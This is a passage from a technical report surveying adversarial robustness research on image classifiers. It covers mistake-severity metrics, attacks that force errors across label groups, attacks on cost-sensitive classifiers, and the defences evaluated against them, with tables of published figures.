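CHAT improves both accuracy and the Average Mistake under attack at every budget. At 4/255, accuracy under PGD rises from 12.33% to 13.36% and the Average Mistake falls from 3.20 to 3.06. Under the three tree-based attacks on the test images, accuracy rises by 1.45 to 1.91 points on average and the Average Mistake falls by 0.16 to 0.18.

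The last column shows that the errors PGD causes are about as distant with CHAT as without it. This gives little support to Jeanneret and colleagues' conclusion that the curriculum makes attacks less severe. The Average Mistake under attack falls mainly because it includes the model's ordinary errors, which become milder with CHAT. CHAT does make the model a little harder to fool. At 8/255, PGD flips 74% of the correctly classified images, compared with 78% without CHAT.

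Adversarial training has a much larger effect on ordinary errors. Bertinetto and colleagues trained the same type of network on the same dataset without any defence. Their network misclassified 44% of unaltered test images, at a mean distance of 2.43. The standard defended model at 4/255 misclassified 69% of unaltered validation images, at a mean distance of 3.21. Averaged over all images, the distance was about twice as large for the defended model (2.20, compared with 1.07), even without an attack. A developer who expects few attacks might reasonably decide that this defence does more harm than good.

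Methods like CHAT also depend on a tree that matches what the photographs look like. Bertinetto and colleagues trained networks with two losses that penalise distant errors more heavily, then repeated the experiment with the tree's nodes shuffled at random. Measured on the tree used in training, the networks' errors were much more distant with the shuffled tree than with the real one. A network may therefore be unable to learn a tree that arranges labels by harm instead of likeness, such as one that puts a deadly mushroom far from its edible lookalike.

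*No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* uses the tree only at prediction time, without changing how the model is trained. Its rule picks the label with the lowest expected distance in the tree, given the model's probabilities. The paper proves that this rule never changes the model's answer when one label has a probability above 50%, so it can't help once an attack has pushed a wrong species above that threshold.

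### What to do about the average

The Average Mistake mixes old errors with new ones. It also has the more basic fault mentioned earlier, that additional mild errors improve it. Suppose a model makes ten errors on 100 images, all at distance 4, so its Average Mistake is 4.0. A second model makes the same ten errors and thirty more at distance 1. Its Average Mistake is (10 × 4 + 30 × 1) / 40 = 1.75, less than half the first model's, even though it makes four times as many errors.

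This happens in practice. The losses that Bertinetto and colleagues tested include soft labels, which give related species part of the credit for a correct answer. Smaller values of the parameter β spread the credit more widely. *Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity* (Garg et al., 2022) compared such methods on iNaturalist-H without an attacker. Soft labels with β = 4 had the lowest Average Mistake of all the methods, at 1.82 compared with 2.39 for ordinary training, but also the highest error rate, at 74.7% compared with 36.4%.

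*No Cost Likelihood Manipulation* counted the mistakes at each distance and found that such methods made about as many severe errors as ordinary training, but many more mild ones. It recommends averaging the distance over all images, counting correct answers as zero. In the invented example, this score rises from 0.40 to 0.70, as it should. For the two real models, the score is 1.36 for soft labels and 0.87 for ordinary training, which reverses their order.

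Garg and colleagues object that this average mostly reflects how many errors a model makes. A model with five errors in 100 images, all at the maximum distance of 7, would score 0.35 and beat the model with ten errors at distance 4. Bertinetto and colleagues had already found that the average over all images rises almost linearly with the error rate, so it adds little to accuracy when comparing ordinary classifiers.

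The objection is fair if the goal is to describe a typical error. But if the goal is to judge total harm, a model that makes half as many errors may deserve the better score, even if each error is somewhat worse. Adding up distances, though, treats one confusion between kingdoms as equal to seven confusions within a genus, and nothing in the tree justifies that ratio.

Garg and colleagues prefer to compare the summed distance of models that make about the same number of errors. Their training method does better than ordinary training on this comparison, with the same error rate (36.4%) and a lower Average Mistake (2.28 instead of 2.39). The comparison is harder to apply to attacks, because NHA@5 flips fewer than half as many images as PGD. The flipped Average Mistake excludes the model's ordinary errors, but it doesn't solve the problem either, because an attack can still raise it by leaving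 images unflipped when only a mild error is possible.

Sani and Anand (2025), in *Hier-COS*, criticise a related score, the mean distance of a model's top 20 guesses, because it ignores their order. On one dataset, the best and worst possible orderings both scored 2.06. They propose a score based on the ranking, which also includes accuracy. Their score suits a field guide app that shows several candidate species, but the order of the other guesses makes no difference for a system that acts on the top label alone.

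For attacks, the best remedy is probably to report the number of new errors at each distance, which Garg and colleagues plot for ordinary errors. This is a simpler form of the table of true and predicted labels described earlier. An average can't replace these counts. The new errors under NHA@5 have a mean distance of 4.8, which could mean that most are at distances 4 and 5, or that about a third confuse species in the same genus and the rest confuse species from different kingdoms.

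## Forcing an error across groups: coarse-label and superclass attacks

In a label tree with only two levels, an error either stays inside the true label's coarse group or leaves it. Coarse accuracy counts only errors that leave the group. Researchers who measured it under attack got very different results depending on whether the attack tried to push images out of their group.

### What untargeted PGD misses

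In *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Ma, Virmaux and colleagues (2021) divided the CIFAR-10 labels into six animals and four vehicles, and used CIFAR-100's own 20 groups of five classes. They ran ordinary untargeted PGD with 20 steps and a budget of 8/255, and counted how many errors stayed in the correct group.

On CIFAR-10, 76% to 80% of the errors under attack stayed within the true label's group, depending on how the model was trained. On CIFAR-100, only 37% to 39% did, so most errors crossed a group boundary. If the wrong labels were random, about 47% would stay in the group on CIFAR-10 and 4% on CIFAR-100. The same models' errors on unaltered images stayed in the group about as often as their errors under attack, 77% to 84% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 34% to 36% on CIFAR-100. As with the ImageNet transfer examples, the attack mainly produced more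 errors of the kind the models already made.

Coarse accuracy measured with an untargeted attack can greatly overstate how well a network resists errors across groups. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, untargeted PGD lowered ordinary accuracy to zero but left coarse accuracy at 79.73%. Any wrong label counted as a success for this attack, and most of the wrong labels happened to fall in the same group, animals or vehicles, as the true one. When Ma and colleagues targeted labels in the other group instead, coarse accuracy fell to zero.

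Any score measured under attack is a useful upper bound only if the attack is designed to lower that score. Anyone who proposes a new measure of severity therefore also needs an attack that optimises it.

### Trying every label outside the group

Ma and colleagues' attack tries the fine labels outside the true group one at a time, running targeted PGD from a new random starting point for each. It stops as soon as one run reaches its target, so on CIFAR-100 an image that resists the attack takes 95 runs. At 200 steps per run, that is 19,000 gradient computations, compared with 200 for one untargeted attack, so the researchers tested only 1,000 images.

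They call this a worst-case attack because it is worst for the defender. Carlini and Wagner would call it the best case, the easiest target to reach, here restricted to labels outside the group. The attack doesn't take into account how harmful each label is. A run also counts as a success only if the image receives that run's target label. If a run targets "tractor" for an image of a trout and the result is "rocket", it counts as a failure even though the error crosses groups, so the published accuracies may be slightly too high.

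The table shows the coarse accuracy of four CIFAR-100 networks under both attacks, with 200 steps and a budget of 8/255. The TRADES defence trains a network to give similar outputs for an image and its attacked version.

| Training | Untargeted PGD | Worst-case attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 24.9% | 0.0% |
| Untargeted PGD | 37.0% | 24.0% |
| PGD aimed outside the group | 40.8% | 21.0% |
| TRADES | 41.3% | 28.8% |

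The third network trained on images that PGD had pushed towards random labels outside their group. It does better than the second network under untargeted PGD but worse under the worst-case attack, by 2.5 to 3.8 points depending on the number of steps. A developer who relied on untargeted PGD to choose between them would have picked the network that does worse under the worst-case attack.

Adding a coarse term to the loss did not solve the problem either. Ma and colleagues trained a small CIFAR-10 network on the usual cross-entropy plus the cross-entropy of the group probabilities. They compared it with a network trained on cross-entropy alone:

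| Attack | Usual loss | Usual loss plus coarse term |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, usual loss | 84.1% | 87.4% |
| Untargeted, combined loss | 78.0% | 81.1% |
| Worst-case | 77.4% | 22.3% |

The second attack has a coarse term in its loss, yet it missed most of the coarse errors that the worst-case attack found in the second network. Ma and colleagues don't explain why, but the pattern resembles gradient masking.

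### One classifier per group

Ma and colleagues propose their own defence, the hierarchical adversarially robust (HAR) network. It has one coarse classifier, which gives a probability for each group, and a fine classifier for each group, which gives the probability of each label within that group. A label's overall probability is the product of the two. The developer trains each classifier separately, against PGD or with TRADES, and trains each fine classifier only on images from its own group.

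The table compares the coarse accuracy of HAR with that of a single network using the same defence. The 25-class dataset is a subset of CIFAR-100 with five groups.

| Dataset | Defence | Untargeted, single | Untargeted, HAR | Worst-case, single | Worst-case, HAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 87.4% | 86.4% | 72.0% | 79.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 88.2% | 86.1% | 79.8% | 81.2% |
| 25 classes | PGD | 70.7% | 63.3% | 42.2% | 52.3% |
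| 25 classes | TRADES | 69.6% | 66.4% | 48.0% | 59.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD | 37.0% | 29.9% | 24.0% | 24.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 41.3% | 32.4% | 28.8% | 28.9% |

HAR looks worse than a single network in every row under untargeted PGD, but it is better in every row under the worst-case attack, by 1.5 to 11 points on the two smaller datasets.

On the full CIFAR-100, the benefit nearly disappears. Gains of 0.4 and 0.1 points correspond to four images and one image out of the 1,000 tested. With fewer attack steps, the difference ranged from 1.2 points in HAR's favour to 0.9 points against it. Each of these accuracies has a standard error of about 1.4 points, though Ma and colleagues call the improvement significant. HAR also needs 21 networks here, with about 103 million parameters in total, compared with 25.6 million for the single network. With PGD training, HAR lowered fine accuracy on unaltered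 images from 58.6% to 48.5%.

One reason for the modest results may be that HAR multiplies the coarse and fine probabilities. Suppose the coarse classifier gives animals 55% and vehicles 45%. The animal classifier gives its top label, "cat", only 40%, while the vehicle classifier gives "truck" 90%. The products are 0.22 for "cat" and about 0.41 for "truck", so HAR outputs "truck" although its coarse classifier favours animals. An attacker can therefore cause a coarse error by making the classifier for the correct group less confident. The experiments fit this explanation. When Ma and colleagues attacked only the coarse part of the PGD-trained HAR network, coarse accuracy was 30.0%, compared with 24.4% when they attacked the whole network.

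Training the coarse classifier on group labels alone may be another weakness. In *Feature Averaging* (2024), networks trained on all ten labels of MNIST and CIFAR-10 were more robust on a two-group task, such as odd versus even digits, than networks trained only on the two group labels. These networks had no adversarial training, however, so the result may not carry over to HAR.

A specialised defence may also gain little on CIFAR-100, where 95 of the 99 wrong labels lie outside the true label's group. An attacker who wants a coarse error therefore has almost the same goal as one who wants any error. *Adversaries With Incentives* (2024), which trains models against attackers with stated preferences, makes this point about an attacker who favours dissimilar labels. For one of its CIFAR-100 networks, such training was no better than ordinary adversarial training.

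### Getting the same errors with fewer runs

In *Superclass Adversarial Attack*, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2022) looked for faster ways to force a coarse error. They compared Ma and colleagues' attack with 19 new ones on CIFAR-100 and on 5,000 ImageNet images, using 100 steps and a perturbation budget of 8/255. Like Ma and colleagues' attack, four of the new ones go through target labels, while the other 15 need only one run. Every attack, including the ordinary untargeted ones used for comparison, stopped as soon as the predicted label left its original group.

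For an adversarially trained CIFAR-100 network, coarse accuracy was 76.5% without an attack and 43.1% under the best untargeted attack. Trying all 95 labels lowered it to 25.4% but took 170 minutes. Kumano and colleagues first sorted the target labels by their logits on the unaltered image, so that the attack began with the ones the model already found most plausible. This gave the same accuracy in 138 minutes. The saving is limited because the order makes no difference for the quarter of images that resist every target. Giving up early saves far more:

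| Targets tried | Coarse accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.2% | 1 minute |
| 3 | 26.1% | 4 minutes |
| 5 | 25.7% | 7 minutes |
| All 95 | 25.4% | 138 minutes |

On ImageNet, the full search took about 34 hours in its original order and 25 hours with sorting. It lowered the coarse accuracy of a defended network to 20.6%, compared with 26.1% for the best untargeted attack. The gap is smaller than on CIFAR-100 because the 558 ImageNet groups contain only 1.79 classes on average. At least a fifth of the groups must contain a single class, and any error on an image from such a group is a coarse error.

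The 15 single-run attacks try to push down the whole group at once. They fall into three families, which combine the values of the group's labels by taking the largest, adding them up, or using LogSumExp, a smooth version of the maximum that gives most weight to the largest values. The table shows the defended CIFAR-100 network's coarse accuracy under four of these attacks, the last three of which also push up the highest-valued label outside the group.

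| What the attack pushes down | 1 step | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities in the group, added up | 73.2% | 72.1% |
| Largest logit in the group | 51.8% | 28.2% |
| LogSumExp of the group's logits | 51.2% | 27.8% |
| Logit times probability, added up | 55.4% | 26.3% |

The first loss, which adds up the cross-entropy for each label in the group, barely works. Kumano and colleagues explain that its terms conflict. For example, an image of a lion might belong to a group with four other large carnivores, and the model might give "lion" 90% and each of the other four 0.5%. As the "lion" logit increases, the cross-entropy for "lion" initially falls by 0.1 per unit, but the cross-entropy for each of the other four rises by 0.9 per unit. The sum therefore rises by 3.5 per unit, so an attack that maximizes it makes the model more confident in "lion".

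Lowering the largest logit, as Jeanneret and colleagues do in NHA, avoids this conflict but can alternate between labels in the group. With 100 steps, the weighted sum in the last row is the strongest single-run attack and takes about a minute. With one step, LogSumExp is the strongest, though it beats the largest logit by only 0.6 points. Kumano and colleagues also list stability as a point of comparison, but they measure only accuracy and running time. For stability, they only explain why some losses oscillate or run out of gradient.

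The strongest single-run attack comes within 0.9 points of the full search, while the best untargeted attack is 17.7 points off. Kumano and colleagues advise against making the full search a standard test because few research groups have the resources to run it. That seems reasonable for routine comparisons, but a difference as small as HAR's 0.4 points on CIFAR-100 is less than the error the single-run attack introduces.

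### Classifiers that choose the group first

A coarse-to-fine classifier avoids HAR's multiplication by picking a group first and then passing the image to that group's fine classifier. Uncertainty among the fine labels can no longer change the group. But if the coarse classifier is wrong, the image goes to a fine classifier that doesn't have the right label.

In *Explainable Adversarial Attacks on Coarse-to-Fine Classifiers*, Heidarizadeh, Hatfield and colleagues (2025) attacked a system that predicts a coarse group and then a fine label within it. The system covered 393 ImageNet classes in eight groups, including birds, vehicles and clothes, and its coarse classifier was 96% accurate. Their attacks use relevance maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to a decision. One version targets the coarse stage by changing the image so that fewer pixels support the current group and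 more support the runner-up. A second version changes the fine label but keeps the group.

In one example, the attack shifts the relevance from a car to the person inside it, and the label changes from "vehicle" to "clothes". A developer can learn from this that the picture contained evidence for both groups. But the relevance methods are weaker attacks than the older PGD and DeepFool. They changed the group for 87.1% to 99.3% of images, depending on the budget, while PGD and DeepFool changed it for every image. DeepFool, which looks for a short path across the nearest decision boundary, also made smaller changes, averaging 0.45% of the image's L2 norm, compared with 2.9% for the relevance attack at its smallest budget.

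Changing the group took a larger perturbation than changing the fine label within it, by a factor of 2.3 for DeepFool and 3.4 for PGD. This offers a little protection, but only against attacks with small perturbation budgets. The system had no adversarial training.

### Groups in recent tests

With vision-language models such as CLIP, a tester can choose how broad the labels are. CLIP compares an image with short texts, so the same model can decide between "horse" and "zebra" or between "equine" and "car". In *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested CLIP models that earlier researchers had hardened against attacks on the exact classes. The models did poorly when attacks targeted labels one level broader, and the altered images often fooled them about the exact class too.

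Dong and colleagues therefore train against an attack that raises the loss at all six levels of the tree, with weights ranging from 1 for the exact class to 1/6 for the broadest level. On 15 datasets with a budget of 1/255, average robust accuracy was 44.3%, compared with 43.9% for the best earlier method. Combining five trees raised it to 45.4%. These figures show that training against attacks on groups can slightly improve robust accuracy on the exact classes, but they don't measure how much harder it has become to force coarse errors.

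Other researchers have changed how they count successful attacks or choose targets. *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (2025) generates adversarial images from text instructions and counts an attack as successful only if the predicted label falls outside the true label's broader WordNet category. *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models* (2025) criticises drawing target labels at random or from the model's own probabilities. It chooses them by similarity of meaning, so that the targets are the same for different models. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) includes the WordNet distance between labels in its measure of how threatening a perturbation is.

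### Letting the model choose the groups

All these studies take their groups from a dataset, a dictionary or a language model. Alkhouri, Bak and colleagues, in *On the Coarse Robustness of Classifiers*, derive them from the classifier under test. They first use targeted PGD to estimate the average L2 change to an input needed to turn each label into each other label. They then look for the grouping where the change needed to cross between groups exceeds the change needed to move within a group by the largest total amount.

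The search finds the two groups that are hardest to tell apart by this measure, moves the label that crosses most easily from one to the other, and repeats. When it returns to a grouping it has already tried, it restarts from a random one. On CIFAR-10, it found the best of 9,330 to 42,525 possible groupings in every test, after about 2,000 to 2,400 rounds on average. With only ten labels, a computer can check every grouping once it has the distances. The search would be more useful with hundreds of labels, but Alkhouri and colleagues didn't test it at that scale.

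The best division of CIFAR-10 into four groups looks sensible: automobile and truck, airplane and ship, dog and horse, and the four other animals. With three groups, however, airplane and ship share a group with bird, cat, deer and frog.

Alkhouri and colleagues then add one output per group to the network and train it on both fine and group labels. With the classes grouped into animals, road vehicles, and airplane and ship, the average change needed for a coarse error rose from 0.216 to 0.396. But the two figures measure different things, because an attack on the ordinary network had to change only the fine label, while an attack on the new network had to change the fine label and the group output together. The extra output protects a system only if the system compares the group output with the fine label and treats a disagreement as a warning.

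The paper's proof that the new training always helps has a similar gap. It relies on the claim that an additional condition can only make the attack harder. That would prove the result if both networks had the same fine outputs, but the networks are trained separately, so those outputs can differ.

### Grouping by harm

The choice of groups can itself change the score. For the same ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the average input change needed for a coarse error was 0.216 with the semantic grouping above and 0.171 with an arbitrary one. Merging groups cannot lower coarse accuracy, and with a single group it is always 100%. Alkhouri and colleagues prevent this extreme by fixing the number of groups, but their search still tends to group labels that the model easily confuses, so coarse accuracy leaves out the errors that an attacker can cause most easily.

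Suppose that changing "pedestrian" to "empty road" takes a perturbation of 0.2, "pedestrian" to "cyclist" takes 0.6, and "cyclist" to "empty road" takes 0.7, with the same values in reverse. If the search has to form two groups, it puts "pedestrian" with "empty road". The smallest perturbation that causes a coarse error on a pedestrian is then 0.6, compared with 0.2 if "pedestrian" were grouped with "cyclist". This threefold increase doesn't make the car any safer, because mistaking a pedestrian for an empty road, its most dangerous error, still takes only 0.2 and now counts as mild.

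A grouping chosen to make a model look robust therefore doesn't show how harmful the model's errors are, but it is useful for diagnosing them. Alkhouri and colleagues note that a small perturbation can change some labels to others with very different meanings. A developer who finds "pedestrian" and "empty road" in the same learned group knows which confusion to work on first. To score the model, the developer should fix the groups before testing, based on which confusions the application can tolerate.

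Standard label groups don't reflect how serious an error is. CIFAR-100 splits vehicles into two groups, so mistaking a bus for a streetcar counts as a coarse error, but mistaking a bicycle for a train doesn't. When a dataset had no label hierarchy, Dong and colleagues asked ChatGPT for broader categories and reviewed the answers by hand. This method is quick, but it doesn't tie the groups to any particular use. Ma and colleagues mention that users could design groups around sensitive errors, and Kumano and colleagues leave grouping by danger to future work.

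Some attackers want an error within a group. *Adversaries With Incentives* includes an attacker who gains only when similar classes are confused. An example would be a fishmonger who wants a cheap fish to pass for an expensive one. Coarse accuracy would count every successful fraud as correct.

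## When the attacker aims at cost: attacks on cost-sensitive classifiers

So far, this report has used the cost matrix only to score a model's errors. A developer can also build it into the model, so the model outputs the label with the lowest expected cost instead of the most probable label. An attacker can then try to raise the cost directly.

### Choosing the cheapest label

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, sets out the rule. For each label k, the classifier computes

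expected cost of k = sum over all classes j of p(j) × C(j, k)

where p(j) is the model's probability for class j and C(j, k) is the cost matrix's entry for row j and column k. It then outputs the label with the lowest result.

Suppose that missing a tumour costs 20 and a false alarm costs 1. If the model assigns malignancy probability p, the expected cost is 20p for the label "benign" and 1 − p for "malignant". "Benign" has the lower expected cost only when p is below 1/21, or about 4.8%. A classifier that outputs the most likely label would switch to "malignant" at 50%.

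With two classes, a probability of 50% means that the logits are equal, and 4.8% means that the "malignant" logit is 3.0 below the "benign" one. The lower threshold therefore adds 3.0 to the gap an attacker must close to hide a tumour, and takes 3.0 off the gap for a false alarm:

| Image | Attacker wants | Gap, likeliest label | Gap, lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour, p = 90% | "Benign" | 2.2 | 5.2 |
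| Healthy tissue, p = 2% | "Malignant" | 3.9 | 0.9 |

Both columns use the same network, and an attacker can move its logits just as easily in both cases, so the rule only shifts the vulnerability from the high-cost error to the low-cost one.

### Three ways to raise the cost

Hartnett, Lohn and Sedlack (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Cost-Sensitive Classifiers*, attacked both kinds of classifier on ImageNet. They used three networks that other researchers had adversarially trained, a ResNeXt-101 and two versions of ResNet-152. They designated 100 random classes as "sensitive", like the malignant tumours. Labelling a sensitive class as insensitive cost 200, and the reverse cost 5. Confusing two sensitive classes cost 2, and two insensitive ones 1. Hartnett and colleagues describe these values as mostly arbitrary.

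All their attacks used PGD with an L-infinity budget of 16/255, four times the usual one for ImageNet. One attack aimed at a random label and another at a label with the highest cost for the true class. The third, which they call the maxi-min attack, raises the expected cost of whichever label is currently cheapest:

loss = min over k of [ sum over j of p(j) × C(j, k) ]

The maxi-min attack's loss doesn't depend on the true label. It is highest where all labels have the same expected cost. In the paper's three-class illustration, missing class 3 costs 10, a false alarm for class 3 costs 3, and confusing classes 1 and 2 costs 1. The loss peaks when the probabilities are 40%, 40% and 20%, where every label has an expected cost of 2.4. A fully successful targeted attack could cause an error costing 10, so the maxi-min attack should be weaker whenever both searches reach their goal. Hartnett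 and colleagues defend the maxi-min attack by arguing that searches often fail to reach their goal.

The table shows the white-box results for ResNeXt-101 after 10 steps, averaged over 50,000 images.

| Attack | Accuracy, likeliest label | Mean cost, likeliest label | Accuracy, lowest cost | Mean cost, lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3% | 6.47 | 61.2% | 2.38 |
| Random target | 57.0% | 8.44 | 41.4% | 2.94 |
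| Costliest target | 56.9% | 8.45 | 41.0% | 2.98 |
| Maxi-min | 60.1% | 13.94 | 49.2% | 3.50 |

Against the classifier that picks the most likely label, the maxi-min attack caused fewer errors than the targeted attacks, but those errors had a much higher average cost. Every error except a missed sensitive class has a cost between 1 and 5, so we can use the published averages to bound the share of sensitive images the model missed. That share was 25% to 31% without an attack, 32% to 40% with random targets, and 61% to 68% under the maxi-min attack. The increase is due to the cost matrix, under which the point where all labels have the same expected cost gives the 100 sensitive classes only about 2% of the probability in total. As an image of a sensitive class moves towards that point, an insensitive class soon becomes its most likely label.

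The lowest-cost classifier had a much lower cost, 3.50, under the same attack, but its accuracy fell to 41% under targeted attacks. Many of the extra errors were presumably false alarms, which are easy to force under this rule.

The classifier that picks the most likely label was unsuited to these costs even before the attack, so the doubling of its mean cost from 6.47 to 13.94 is less alarming than it looks. A program that ignored the photograph and always output the same sensitive class would have a mean cost of 4.70, lower than the classifier's cost on unaltered images. The rise from 2.38 to 3.50 better indicates what the attack can do to a system designed for these costs.

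### What adversarial training did and did not prevent

The networks had been trained on targeted adversarial examples and resisted targeted attacks fairly well. Accuracy with the most likely label fell by only 11 percentage points, and aiming at the costliest label instead of a random one made almost no difference. For an image of a sensitive class, about nine in ten random targets are insensitive classes, which are already the costliest. The training gave much less protection against the maxi-min loss.

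The cost matrix's contribution to that attack's success is harder to determine. Hartnett and colleagues did not run ordinary untargeted PGD, so some of the increase may come from dropping the fixed target. They also didn't try a loss that combines the true label with the matrix. For an image of a sensitive class, an attack using such a loss could lower the scores of all the sensitive classes together, much as Kumano and colleagues' attacks do for a coarse group.

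Ten steps is also a short search. A further test ran the attacks for up to 1,000 steps on 10,000 images, and many became much stronger over the first 100 or 200 steps. The maxi-min attack remained much stronger than the others against the classifier that picks the most likely label, but lost its advantage against the one that picks the lowest-cost label. This fits the theory that a targeted attack does more damage once it has time to reach its target, although the confidence intervals were wide.

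For the black-box tests, Hartnett and colleagues submitted the images made on ResNeXt-101 to the two ResNet-152 networks. When the networks predicted the most likely label, the maxi-min attack raised their mean costs from 7.22 to 11.68 and from 7.73 to 12.03, a smaller increase than in the white-box test. When they predicted the lowest-cost label, the costs rose by about 1.0 and 1.1, from 2.68 to 3.66 and from 2.91 to 3.99. The white-box increase was also 1.1, so keeping the network secret gave the lowest-cost classifier little protection.

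The lowest-cost rule also needs accurate probabilities. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that labels it gives a probability of 90% are correct 90% of the time. Hartnett and colleagues calibrated ResNeXt-101 by dividing its logits by 1.124. The maxi-min attack raised the lowest-cost classifier's mean cost to 4.16 when only the attacker used the calibrated probabilities, but the cost was 3.39 when the classifier used them too. Under targeted attacks, however, calibration slightly increased the classifier's mean cost, from about 3.0 to 3.2.

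Hartnett and colleagues treated the choice of attack and defence as a game and found one stable outcome, in which both sides calibrate and the attacker uses maxi-min. They note that this result may change with the strength of the attack. It may well, since the game used figures from 10-step attacks, and longer searches favoured the targeted attacks.

### Costs that nobody knows exactly

These experiments assume that the attacker knows the cost matrix. Hartnett and colleagues leave open how well an attacker would do without it, and whether the attacker could infer it from the classifier's predictions.

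In the tumour example, this would be easy for an attacker who can see the model's probabilities as well as its labels. The label changes at 4.8%, so the attacker can infer that a missed tumour costs 20 times as much as a false alarm. The attacker needs only this ratio, because multiplying every cost by the same number doesn't change any label. But a full matrix for 1,000 classes has 999,000 costs, so the attacker would have to guess at a simple structure, such as a division into sensitive and insensitive classes.

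The defender may not know the costs either. Hartnett and colleagues point out how hard it is to turn vague values that people only loosely share into numbers, and suggest studying a cost matrix with random errors. If a missed tumour could be 10 to 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold could be anywhere from 9.1% down to 2.0%. A defender who can say how likely each of these costs is can use their average, because the expected cost of a label depends only on the mean of each matrix entry. If that average is wrong, however, an attacker can cause one of the two errors more easily.

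### The attacker's gain and the defender's loss

Hartnett and colleagues' game is zero-sum, meaning that the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses. This describes a saboteur, but many attackers want something for themselves. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, gave the two sides separate values in an early study of spam filters:

| Outcome | Spammer | Filter |
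|---|---|---|
| Spam gets through | 20 | −1 |
| Filter blocks spam | 0 | 1 |
| Legitimate email gets through | 0 | 1 |
| Filter blocks legitimate email | 0 | −10, −100 or −1,000 |

The spammer also incurs a cost for each change to a message. In one version, each added word costs 1, so disguising a message is worthwhile only if it takes about 20 words or fewer.

Dalvi and colleagues tested a filter that weighs the evidence from each word separately on 2,412 legitimate emails and 481 spam messages. With a penalty of 10 for blocking a legitimate email, the filter missed 94 spam messages before the attack and all 481 after the spammer added words. Their improved filter accounts for which spam messages the spammer could have turned into the email it received, and how probable each one is. It missed 93 spam messages and blocked no legitimate email.

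At the highest penalty, blocking one legitimate email counts as a larger loss for the filter than letting all 481 spam messages through. The spammer gains nothing from a blocked legitimate email, so a test that assumed an attacker trying to maximise the filter's loss would concentrate on an error this spammer has no reason to cause.

The difference also affects whether the lowest-cost rule helps. A clinic that alters scans to bill for unnecessary treatment wants false alarms, and in the tumour example the rule cuts the gap the clinic has to close from 3.9 to 0.9. Predicting which errors will be attempted requires knowing the attacker's gains, because the defender's costs only determine how bad each error is.

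Dalvi and colleagues assume that each side knows the other's values and that the spammer knows the filter, though they concede this is unlikely in practice. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, call the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic and study how an attacker can learn enough about a classifier to evade it.

Several later papers use "cost" for the attacker's expenses, like the spammer's price per word. *CaFA* (2025) limits the effort an attacker may put into altering a table row. In *Rewriting the Budget*, Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) reduce the total cost of a black-box attack when some queries to the model cost more than others. Neither quantity measures the harm to the defender. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) considers the attacker's gain as well as the expense, since one successful fraud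 can be worth more than another.

### The same error in different situations

A cost matrix assigns one number to each pair of labels, but the harm from an error can also depend on the situation. In *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, Dreossi, Jha and Seshia (2018) argue that testers should look for misclassifications that make the whole system fail. Their example is an automatic braking system that uses an image classifier to detect obstacles and must keep the car at least 2 metres from them.

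They first analyse the system as if the classifier were always right, and then as if it were always wrong. The classifier's errors matter in situations that are safe in the first analysis but not in the second, so they search for misclassified images in those situations. They vary the position of another car and the brightness of the scene instead of making small changes to pixels. In one misclassified image, the other car was too far away to be a hazard. In another, it was slightly on the wrong side of the road and close enough to threaten a collision. A matrix with a single entry for overlooking a car would count these two errors as equally harmful.

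Dreossi and colleagues also trained a small network to detect cows on the road in a driving simulator. It was 95% accurate, but the car still hit the cow when it had certain positions and colours. After they added misclassified images to the training data and retrained the network, the car still hit the cow, but at a lower speed because the network detected it earlier. Neither accuracy nor a count of collisions would have shown this improvement. Testing in this detail requires a model of the whole system, and Zhang and Evans object that the approach provides no formal method for training a classifier.

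### Protecting chosen classes

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Learning with Cost-Sensitive Classes*, build costs into adversarial training to protect one class at a time. They give the example of banknotes, where a forger would rather attack the $100 note than the $1 note. Their method adds the expected cost of the model's output to the usual loss. Any error into or out of the protected class costs 10, and every other error costs 1. Mistaking a $1 note for a $100 note therefore counts the same as the reverse, although only one of these errors would enrich the forger. (*Directional Adversarial Training for Cost Sensitive Deep Learning Classification Applications* (2019) instead lets the developer choose the directions between classes in which the model needs robustness.)

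On CIFAR-10, Shen and colleagues trained a separate small network to protect each of the ten classes. Under PGD at 8/255, accuracy on the protected class averaged 46.3%, compared with 16.4% for an undefended network. But they don't report results for an adversarially trained network with equal error costs, so the improvement may come from adversarial training alone. Accuracy was lowest for cats, at 21.5% even with protection. Tian and colleagues' adversarially trained network classified 25.3% of cats correctly under PGD without giving them special protection, though the networks and test conditions differ. Shen and colleagues also don't report accuracy on the other nine classes, so we can't tell how much protecting one class lowered accuracy on the rest.

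The test attacks also provided only weak evidence of robustness. Five of the six were FGSM, PGD or close relatives of them, and none was designed for this defence. For trucks, the protected network scored 54.7% under FGSM and 56.1% under PGD, although a well-tuned PGD attack, which takes many steps, should reduce accuracy at least as much as single-step FGSM. The sixth attack, Carlini-Wagner, reduced accuracy to zero for every class and every network. Shen and colleagues take this as a sign of gradient masking, but it could also mean that the attack made larger changes than the others. They state that all perturbations stayed within an L-infinity limit, but don't explain how they imposed one on an attack that normally has none.

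On CIFAR-100, with a larger network and three protected classes, accuracy on those classes never rose above about 4% under any of the attacks. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the method failed there. Zhang and Evans avoid depending on test attacks by proving which costly errors are impossible within the budget.

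## Guarantees weighted by a cost matrix: the MNIST and CIFAR-10 study

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within the budget can cause a given error on a given image. Zhang and Evans used certificates that each cover one wrong label, so a developer can ask for proof that no such perturbation makes the classifier read a handwritten four as a nine, without also asking for proof of the reverse.

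### A guaranteed margin for each wrong label

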